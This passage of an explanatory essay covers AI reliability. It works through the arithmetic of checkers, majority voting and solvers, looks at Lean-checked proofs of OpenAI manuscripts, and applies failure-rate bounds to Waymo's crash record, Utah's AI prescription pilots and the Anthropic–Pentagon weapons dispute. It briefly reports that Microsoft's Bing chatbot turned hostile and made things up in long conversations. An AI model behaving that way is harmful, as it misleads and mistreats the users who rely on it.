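Developers can also check each answer, before the user sees it, with the kind of program that the auditors used. Suppose 11 claims in 100 lack support, and the checker is equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims. A checker that judges 98% of claims correctly, the rate of agreement with people in the audit of trending searches, would flag about 13 claims, 11 of them correctly. At 81%, the rate in the health audit, it would flag about 26 claims, only 9 of them correctly. The weaker checker could still help a person decide what to read first,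 but software that deleted everything it flagged would remove 17 supported claims along with the 9 unsupported ones.

### Voting among repeated runs

Developers can run a model several times on the same question and use the most common answer. Suppose each of three runs is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that exactly two are wrong is $3p^2(1-p)$ and the chance that all three are wrong is $p^3$, so the chance of a wrong majority is

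$3p^2 - 2p^3$

If $p$ is 10%, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Voting raises the error rate if a model is usually wrong, for example from 60% to 65%. The formula assumes that wrong runs all give the same answer, as they must on a yes-or-no question. If three runs give three different dates, there is no majority and the system can decline to answer.

The weak assumption is that errors are independent across runs. If the error rate is still 10% but every run gives the same wrong answer on some questions, voting can't correct those answers, because it removes only the errors that vary from run to run.

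| Questions that every run gets wrong | Error rate with 3 votes | Error rate with 5 votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| 6% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| 9% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Repeated runs of one model share many errors. In Humanity's First Exam, the top models' failures were concentrated in particular families of questions. Using different models should help, but they are trained on much of the same public writing, and those with web access may find the same pages. In the broadcasters' audit, three of the four assistants named the late Pope Francis as the current pope at least once, so a vote among them could have confirmed the error. This one example doesn't show how often models share errors, but a developer can measure that by giving several models the same questions and counting how often they choose the same wrong answer.

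Voting also multiplies the computation needed, and it works better for short answers than for long ones, which have to be split into claims first. For an agent, voting has to happen before it acts, because further runs can't undo an action such as deleting a database.

### A model that proposes and a program that checks

Neurosymbolic systems join a neural network to explicit facts and rules, an approach Marcus recommends. In his interview with Hoffmann, he compared language models to the fast, reflexive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System One, and classical AI to the slower, deliberate System Two. Marcus thinks machines should use both, as people do. The symbolic part of a neurosymbolic system may be a database, a solver or a proof checker. In one common design, the model proposes an answer and a program accepts or rejects it.

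A perfect checker makes an unreliable model much more useful. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts. If a program recognises every correct solution and rejects everything else, ten independent attempts will produce at least one accepted solution 97% of the time. With such a checker, the score that matters is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

An imperfect checker is riskier, because each retry gives it another chance to accept an error. Suppose the system tries until the checker accepts something, and the checker accepts all correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. If the model is right with probability $p$ on each attempt, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

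$\frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}$

With $f$ at 1%, 0.1% of accepted answers are wrong if the model is right 90% of the time, and 8.3% are wrong if it is right 10% of the time. Estimating how many accepted answers are wrong therefore requires both the checker's error rate and the model's.

### One airline question, from policy to verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a checker called Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a document of rules, which a language model translates into variables and if-then rules. In one AWS example, an airline requires passengers to email any correction to the spelling of a name within 24 hours of buying the ticket.

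Suppose a passenger who bought a ticket three days ago asks an airline's chatbot whether she can still correct her surname, and the chatbot drafts the answer "Yes, just email us". The check would go as follows (the variable names are invented).

1. The system already holds a rule made from the policy: $\text{correction allowed} \rightarrow (\text{by email}) \wedge (\text{hours since purchase} \le 24)$.
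2. A language model translates the question and the draft into values: correction allowed is true, by email is true, and hours since purchase is 72.
3. The system repeats the translation and tests whether the versions are logically equivalent, a step that *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes. This is a form of voting, so it can miss a mistake that every translation shares.
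4. A solver, a program that works out whether statements can all be true together, finds that 72 hours breaks the 24-hour limit. The system returns a verdict of "invalid" with the rule that the draft broke.
5. The airline's own software then rewrites the draft, asks the passenger a question or withholds the answer. The AWS product only reports what it finds and does not block anything.

AWS's launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), cites "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. A research paper on the system, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), reports soundness above 99% on datasets the system was not trained on, meaning that it rarely approved an answer that did not follow from the rules.

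A checker can be very sound if it approves very little. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) calls this a significant pitfall, because the system's designers deliberately gave up recall, the share of correct answers the checker approves. If a checker approved only 40 of 100 correct answers (an invented figure), the airline would have to rewrite the other 60 or pass them to staff. Selective answering involves the same trade-off between errors and coverage.

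An answer can also pass the check but be wrong. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". The system might approve this claim if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. In the airline example, the solver would use the passenger's own account of when she bought the ticket unless the airline's software looked up the date.

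Someone also has to check that the formal rules match the written policy. AWS's *Prove it part 2* warns that vague variable descriptions give the model too little information to identify what the variables represent. A policy of several hundred pages can produce thousands of rules, and *LLMs + Security = Trouble* says these are increasingly difficult for experts to check by hand.

People find even a small number of formal rules hard to review. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested people on reviewing changes to the rules that control access to cloud systems. On the hardest part of the task, 39% of the reviews were right. This rose to 93% when a tool gave reviewers a readable summary of which requests the rules allowed. The tool used a language model to simplify a formally derived summary, and rejected any version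 that differed too much from the original.

### How much a solver adds

In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, IBM researchers Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) measured what a solver adds to a language model. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each written policy into a logic program once. For each question, a smaller model then extracted the facts, such as the weight of a bag, and a solver applied the rules. For comparison, the same smaller model received the whole policy and answered directly.

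| Task and model | Model alone | Model with solver |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees, GPT-OSS 120B | 38% | 100% |
| Airline baggage fees, Granite-4.1 8B | 1% | 61% |
| Income tax, GPT-OSS 120B | 10% | 31% |
| Basketball salary rules, GPT-OSS 120B | 25% | 48% |
| Workplace conduct, GPT-OSS 120B | 95% | 96% |

The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, and for the model alone it uses the better of two prompts. The solver also made the system much less sensitive to wording. When the researchers paraphrased the baggage questions or added distractions and emotional language, GPT-OSS alone fell to 27%, but with the solver it stayed at 98%. Rewording was one of the main weaknesses of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

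On income tax, all four models in the study scored 31% with the solver, although the largest had about fifteen times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest. This suggests that the main fault was in the logic program they shared rather than in how each model extracted the facts. Nair and colleagues acknowledge known gaps in some of their translations. A solver applies a flawed rule the same way every time, so such an error would affect every customer in the same situation.

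The solver did not help with the workplace rules, because the language model still had to judge whether behaviour was acceptable. Even the baggage rules allowed more than one result for 94 of 300 questions, and the researchers told the solver to choose the cheapest.

The comparison probably overstates what solvers would add to the best current systems. It tested open models rather than the leading ones, and when they answered the baggage questions without a solver, they wrote only about 63 tokens on average, too few to show much of their arithmetic. Letting a model write program code is not always enough either. Nair and colleagues cite a separate test of the baggage task in which GPT-5.1 wrote code and still reached only 40%.

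### Mathematics and the October manuscripts

Mathematics is the clearest success for this approach, because a proof can be checked without any facts about the world. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a mathematician or an AI model writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that only the kernel has to be trusted, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. If a model hallucinates a step, the proof fails to compile, however convincing it looks.

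On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

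None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that Lean-checked proofs are more reliable, because all three withdrawals came from a single sign error and a manuscript picked at random had about a 55% chance of having no code anyway. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean's kernel would have rejected an argument that depended on the wrong sign. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". By 10 October, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes as normal in frontier mathematics.

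Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may differ from the theorem people have in mind. The Xena post illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number of at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a formal statement that doesn't exclude 0 is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed but will not accept a proof of it.

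A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a theorem is supposed to cover all numbers above 3, but the code accidentally covers only numbers that are both above and below 3, the statement is trivially true because no such numbers exist. Lean will correctly accept a proof of it, but that proof is no evidence that the original theorem is true.

According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code from OpenAI have code that neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so the presence of Lean code does not necessarily mean that Lean has checked a paper's main result.

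A formal statement is harder to check the more new definitions it needs. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematics library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. The AI company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but to check the statement of that theorem, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

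Running the check can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code exhausted his computer's memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until he had compiled it, which he did on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him. The kernel can also contain mistakes, and Lean's developers have had to deal with at least one bug that affected its soundness.

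By 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later this check and others were still incomplete for many of the papers, though according to the Xena post there was no reason to expect failures. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

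Translating ordinary language into formal logic is even harder outside mathematics. Software can easily test whether a formula is grammatical, but the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) calls checking its meaning an open challenge. One method translates the formula back into ordinary language and then into logic again, and uses a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. However, the formulas will also match if the model misunderstands a phrase the same way each time. A proof also doesn't check facts about the world. Verification can guarantee that a program multiplies a child's weight by the right dose per kilogram, but not that the nurse entered the right weight.

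### Marcus's remedy, or just better tools?

These results support Marcus, who told Hoffmann that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is a neurosymbolic system, and that investors were neglecting such hybrids in favour of language models. Adding a solver raised one model's score on baggage fees from 38% to 100% without further training. In mathematics, the results that a symbolic program has checked deserve the most trust.

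The opposing view is that language models turned out to be able to do much of the reasoning and needed only good tools. Lean's kernel checks proofs but does not discover them, and OpenAI's model produced its manuscripts itself. Avigad and colleagues, experts in formal proof, write that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally". de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving that rewrote a file-compression library in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. These results are hard to reconcile with Marcus's remarks to Hoffmann that generative AI doesn't work for formal reasoning and that adding more data was yielding diminishing returns.

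Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If every language model with a calculator counts as neurosymbolic, Marcus is right almost automatically. Asking which component does the reasoning is more useful. In IBM's system, the solver applies the rules and the language model mainly reads the input, much as Marcus proposed. In mathematics, the neural network finds the argument and the symbolic program checks it. Marcus did not expect language models to be good at finding arguments.

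The evidence supports Marcus's view that checks outside the model are valuable, but not his view of the limits of neural networks' reasoning. The quality of the network still matters in hybrid systems. With the same solver, GPT-OSS scored 100% on baggage fees and Granite only 61%. A fairer test of the two views would give a leading model from late 2026 the baggage policy, a code interpreter and no time limit, then compare its answers with the solver's.

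## Limits on use, staged release and operating records

Sources, solvers and proof checkers remove many errors but not all, so somebody has to decide how many failures are acceptable. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and railway signals have made that decision for decades. They limit the conditions in which a system operates, set a target for how often it may fail in those conditions, and keep checking that it meets the target after it enters service.

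### How engineers decide that a system is safe enough

The engineers write down the conditions the system must cope with, such as temperatures, speeds and sensor faults, and promise nothing outside them. They set a target failure rate for those conditions, which is lower the more harm a failure would do. They then write a safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence that the system meets its target. Once the system is in use, operators report incidents, including near misses, and the engineers learn where the safety case was wrong. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a letter from five researchers to a US government standards centre, credits anonymous incident reports with "enormous safety gains" in aviation.

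The targets are far stricter than anything in the tests of chatbots. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For industrial plants, they cite safety integrity level 4, the strictest of four grades, as a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. For a device that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shut-off valve, that figure is the strict end of level 4, which covers probabilities from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 100,000 each time the device has to act.

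The Princeton letter estimates that an AI agent working alone in critical infrastructure would need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. In March 2026 it reported that no current agent came close, and that ordinary progress was unlikely to close the gap within a few years because the last fractions of a percent of failures are the hardest to remove. Its data covered models released up to late 2025, so the finding that no agent came close may already be out of date for some well-defined tasks.

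### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about

$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$

A hundred trials without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 3%, and nothing lower.

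| Target failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (99.9% success) | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (99.999% success) | 300,000 |
| 1 per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 474,000 trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. With three failures, the tester needs about 775,000.

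Engineers meet reliability targets for aircraft by combining parts, since nobody flies a new aircraft for three billion hours (more than 340,000 years) before selling it. If three control channels fail independently, each once in a thousand hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. AI developers can't do the same by running one model three times, because repeated runs share many of their errors.

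A popular chatbot can gather 300,000 trials quickly. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked one question a week, that many would arrive in under three minutes. Checking the answers for errors, at a minute each, would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Graders also miss errors. If they miss 40%, the upper bound on the failure rate after n answers with no detected failures is 5/n instead of 3/n, and they would have to grade 500,000 answers for the same bound.

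The trials also have to resemble real use. A record of 300,000 correct answers about adult doses doesn't support any conclusion about doses for infants. Asking 3,000 questions a hundred times each is also inadequate, because it mostly measures consistency on those questions.

### Starting again after an update

A test record describes the version that was tested. On a strict view, $n$ returns to zero when a developer replaces the model. Most engineers would consider that wasteful after a small change, but it is hard to tell which changes to a language model are small. Rabanser and colleagues warn that even a minor edit to an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour, and the Princeton letter adds that newer models are not always more reliable than the ones they replace.

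Rerunning the old tests will catch a large deterioration but not a small one at these failure rates. To have an 80% chance of noticing that failures had doubled from 1 to 2 in 100,000, a tester would need over two million trials of each version. Rabanser and colleagues want organisations to assess reliability before every change to a model, its instructions or its surrounding software, much as engineers review a safety case after modifying a plant. A hospital could also insist on keeping one version for a year. It would keep that version's known faults too, but this may be better than changing versions when staff have learned where those faults are.

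### Waymo's record

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the longest public record of any AI system whose failures can kill people. It began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same cities.

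| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

By this estimate, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo made this comparison itself, and it involved judgments such as raising the human crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The reduction also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

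*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of any kind that a person would normally report to the police. The institute could make this comparison only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and other companies don't publish their mileage.

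Deaths are harder to assess. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so by the 3/n rule a company would need around 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse. Waymo has only just driven that far. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also see the data as limited because they come only from urban roads that the company mapped in advance.

Waymo's cars would fall far short of aviation's safety standard. Assuming they averaged 20 miles an hour, they had a serious-injury crash about once every 4.5 million hours, over two hundred times as often as aviation allows a catastrophic failure. But human drivers have such crashes about twenty times as often as Waymo does. How reliable a system has to be depends partly on what it replaces, and robotaxis replace human drivers, who may be tired or distracted by their phones.

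### The freeway suspension

The human benchmark in Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where the company's cars have had problems. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began restoring the rides in late July, according to Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Between those dates, it issued a recall over cars that had driven past signs closing a ramp, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

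The fault came back, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 6 November a Waymo also tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that five days later California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and that a spokesman for the state's motor vehicle department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city that had them.

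The two recalls that followed each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerned cars that didn't respond properly to police directing traffic, and Waymo had already updated its software to fix this. The other concerned closed lanes, and by the end of November Waymo's only remedy was to keep its cars off freeways.

The company reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so those incidents don't change its 82% figure. A crash rate leaves out a car that drives through a work zone and happens to hit nobody, which is why aviation collects reports of near misses.

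Updates don't always fix the fault they target. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining whether a software change in late 2025 kept Waymo's cars from driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The cars committed most of their violations after Waymo said it had installed the fix. Waymo's 271 million miles also combine many software versions, so they are better evidence about how the company develops and corrects its cars than about the version on the road today.

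### What carries over to chatbots

Waymo's safety figures are not evidence that chatbots are safe. The cars do one job in mapped areas, and their crashes are easy to detect. Federal rules require Waymo to report crashes, police records provide a human crash rate for comparison, and the company can take its whole fleet off a type of road within days.

General chatbots lack most of these safeguards. Rabanser and colleagues explain that classical reliability engineering needs an agreed definition of failure, a known pattern of use and a bounded set of conditions, and that language-model agents have none of these yet. An agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule, which leaves it unclear whether the agent failed. The same model may get a question about divorce law and then one about a rash, so its use is hard to define in advance. Errors are also hard to count because a wrong answer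 leaves no visible damage. No agency records how often friends, search engines or doctors answer the same question wrongly, so there is no official baseline for comparison.

The practice of limiting use does carry over. Microsoft did this crudely in 2023 by capping the length of conversations with its new Bing chatbot, which had become hostile and made things up in long ones. A business can go much further by giving a model one task, a short list of permitted actions and a way to undo them. Being able to undo actions makes each failure less harmful, though no less frequent, so the business can accept a looser reliability target.

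### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying this approach with prescription renewals. Its AI office can agree with an industry's regulator to adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for "a limited, supervised period", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In January 2026 the office began a 12-month pilot with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. A physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class. After that, the AI renews prescriptions without approval and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

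In October Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before it goes out, reviews the next 400 afterward, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

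The 3/n rule gives an idea of what these reviews could establish if they turned up no errors at all.

| Reviews with no errors found | Error rate ruled out, if reviewers catch everything | If reviewers miss 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, before dispatch) | above 3% | above 5% |
| 250 (Doctronic, per class of drug) | above 1.2% | above 2% |
| 500 (Nolla, before sampling begins) | above 0.6% | above 1% |

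That may well be enough for an acne cream, since most mistakes would leave the patient with a sore face and a few lost weeks. It is weak evidence for drugs that control blood sugar. The later sampling matters more for those drugs, but if 10% of renewals are sampled, it takes 30,000 renewals to produce the 3,000 error-free reviews that would support an upper limit of one error in a thousand.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter on 20 April strongly recommending suspension of the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state had added three more pilots by October. Public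 Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, disputes that prescription renewals are low-risk paperwork, because the patient's condition may have changed, a blood test may be overdue, or a new medicine may interact with the old one.

Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). That figure doesn't answer the objection, because it measures treatment plans rather than renewals and doesn't show who was right in the other 1%. Reviewing the paperwork can also miss errors. Many participants in the Oxford trial left out symptoms, and if a patient similarly never mentions a new side effect, the renewal will look correct to both the AI and the physician who checks it. The state would have to follow up with patients to find those errors.

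### The dispute over autonomous weapons

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person's approval, so nobody can catch its mistakes. In February 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department disputed whether the company could rule out this use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a public statement on 26 February that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic also refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans.

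The department wanted permission to use the models for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

The two sides' stated positions on the weapons themselves, then, were not far apart, but they disagreed about who decides. Amodei's judgment deserves some weight, because sellers rarely understate what their products can do and his company lost a customer over it, but neither side's statement included a failure rate or an acceptable limit for one. A failure rate would be hard to establish, because the 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use, and in a war the enemy tries to create conditions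 that differ from the trials.

### Approval before release

Marcus told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI should go through a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, before companies deploy it widely. One reason to release a product in phases is that fewer people are harmed before the developer discovers a problem. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in a thousand. If the developer releases it to 3,000 people and follows them up, there is a 95% chance that at least one case appears, and the expected number of people harmed is three. Releasing it to a million people at once would harm about a thousand.

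The comparison with medicines is limited because AI models change quickly. A drug stays the same molecule throughout a trial, but companies replaced the models in the Kenyan and Oxford trials before the results came out. Phases based on a number of uses, like the prescriptions in Utah, therefore suit software better than phases lasting years. Such phases work only if somebody follows up with the people affected, which developers of consumer chatbots can't easily do when the harm happens offline.

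His other proposal is an international agency for AI, which could define what counts as an incident and collect reports so that countries can learn from each other's failures. It could hardly set one failure rate for everything a chatbot does. No international body currently has the power to approve AI products.

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a legal standard. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions, design the system to withstand errors and faults, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The article sets no numerical threshold, and the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose. This is sensible for a law that covers so many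 products, but it leaves technical standards and regulators with the harder task of deciding what that level is.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, but amendments agreed this year moved the date to 2 December 2027. The amendments also moved the date for AI inside products covered by their own safety laws, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people ask it about their health, so Article 15 will not cover most of the answers in the audits even after these duties start.

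### Is deployment too fast?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers behind the reliability metrics, agree with Marcus that AI agents are unreliable but draw a calmer conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that safety concerns, regulation and organisations' habits slow adoption in high-stakes work, even after better models are released. They add that many of the systems used to make consequential decisions about people still rely on old, simple statistical methods.

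Waymo fits their account. Seventeen years after the project began, it has fewer than 4,500 cars, and a state regulator took them off freeways within a week of the incident with the patrol cars. These checks are imperfect, though. Waymo returned to freeways in July with a fault that it had already recalled its cars to fix, and the incidents resumed within months. Utah continued a pilot after most of the medical board had asked the state to stop it. One can read that as a regulator doing its job, since the pilot has limits and reviews, or as a regulator overriding the people best placed to judge.

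The argument is weakest where no organisation makes the decision. A hospital has to approve a tool before its doctors rely on it, but a patient at home, or a litigant or lawyer drafting a filing, doesn't need anyone's permission. Over a billion people began using chatbots within four years, and nobody separates their serious questions from the trivial majority. Even inside hospitals, clinicians were using Epic's summaries millions of times a month before outside researchers had measured the errors in one of its tools. So Marcus's premise that AI is deployed faster than its problems are fixed holds for individuals using general chatbots and for some office software, but it describes driverless cars poorly.

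Delay also has a downside, which depends on how much good the system does. By Waymo's figures, keeping its cars off city streets until now would have meant 841 more crashes with injuries. The case against delay is much weaker for the medical chatbots of 2024, because their users in the Oxford trial chose no better than people with a search engine. Newer models may have changed that, but their benefit has to be measured before anyone can count losing it as a downside of delay.

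Blocking medical questions might not make anyone safer, because a parent who can't ask a chatbot about a feverish child at night would probably search Google and read the AI Overview instead. A narrower rule would be easier to defend. It would let the chatbot answer, but require it to ask about the few symptoms that signal an emergency and refer the parent to a doctor if any are present. The developer could test that behaviour 30,000 times before release and again after every update.
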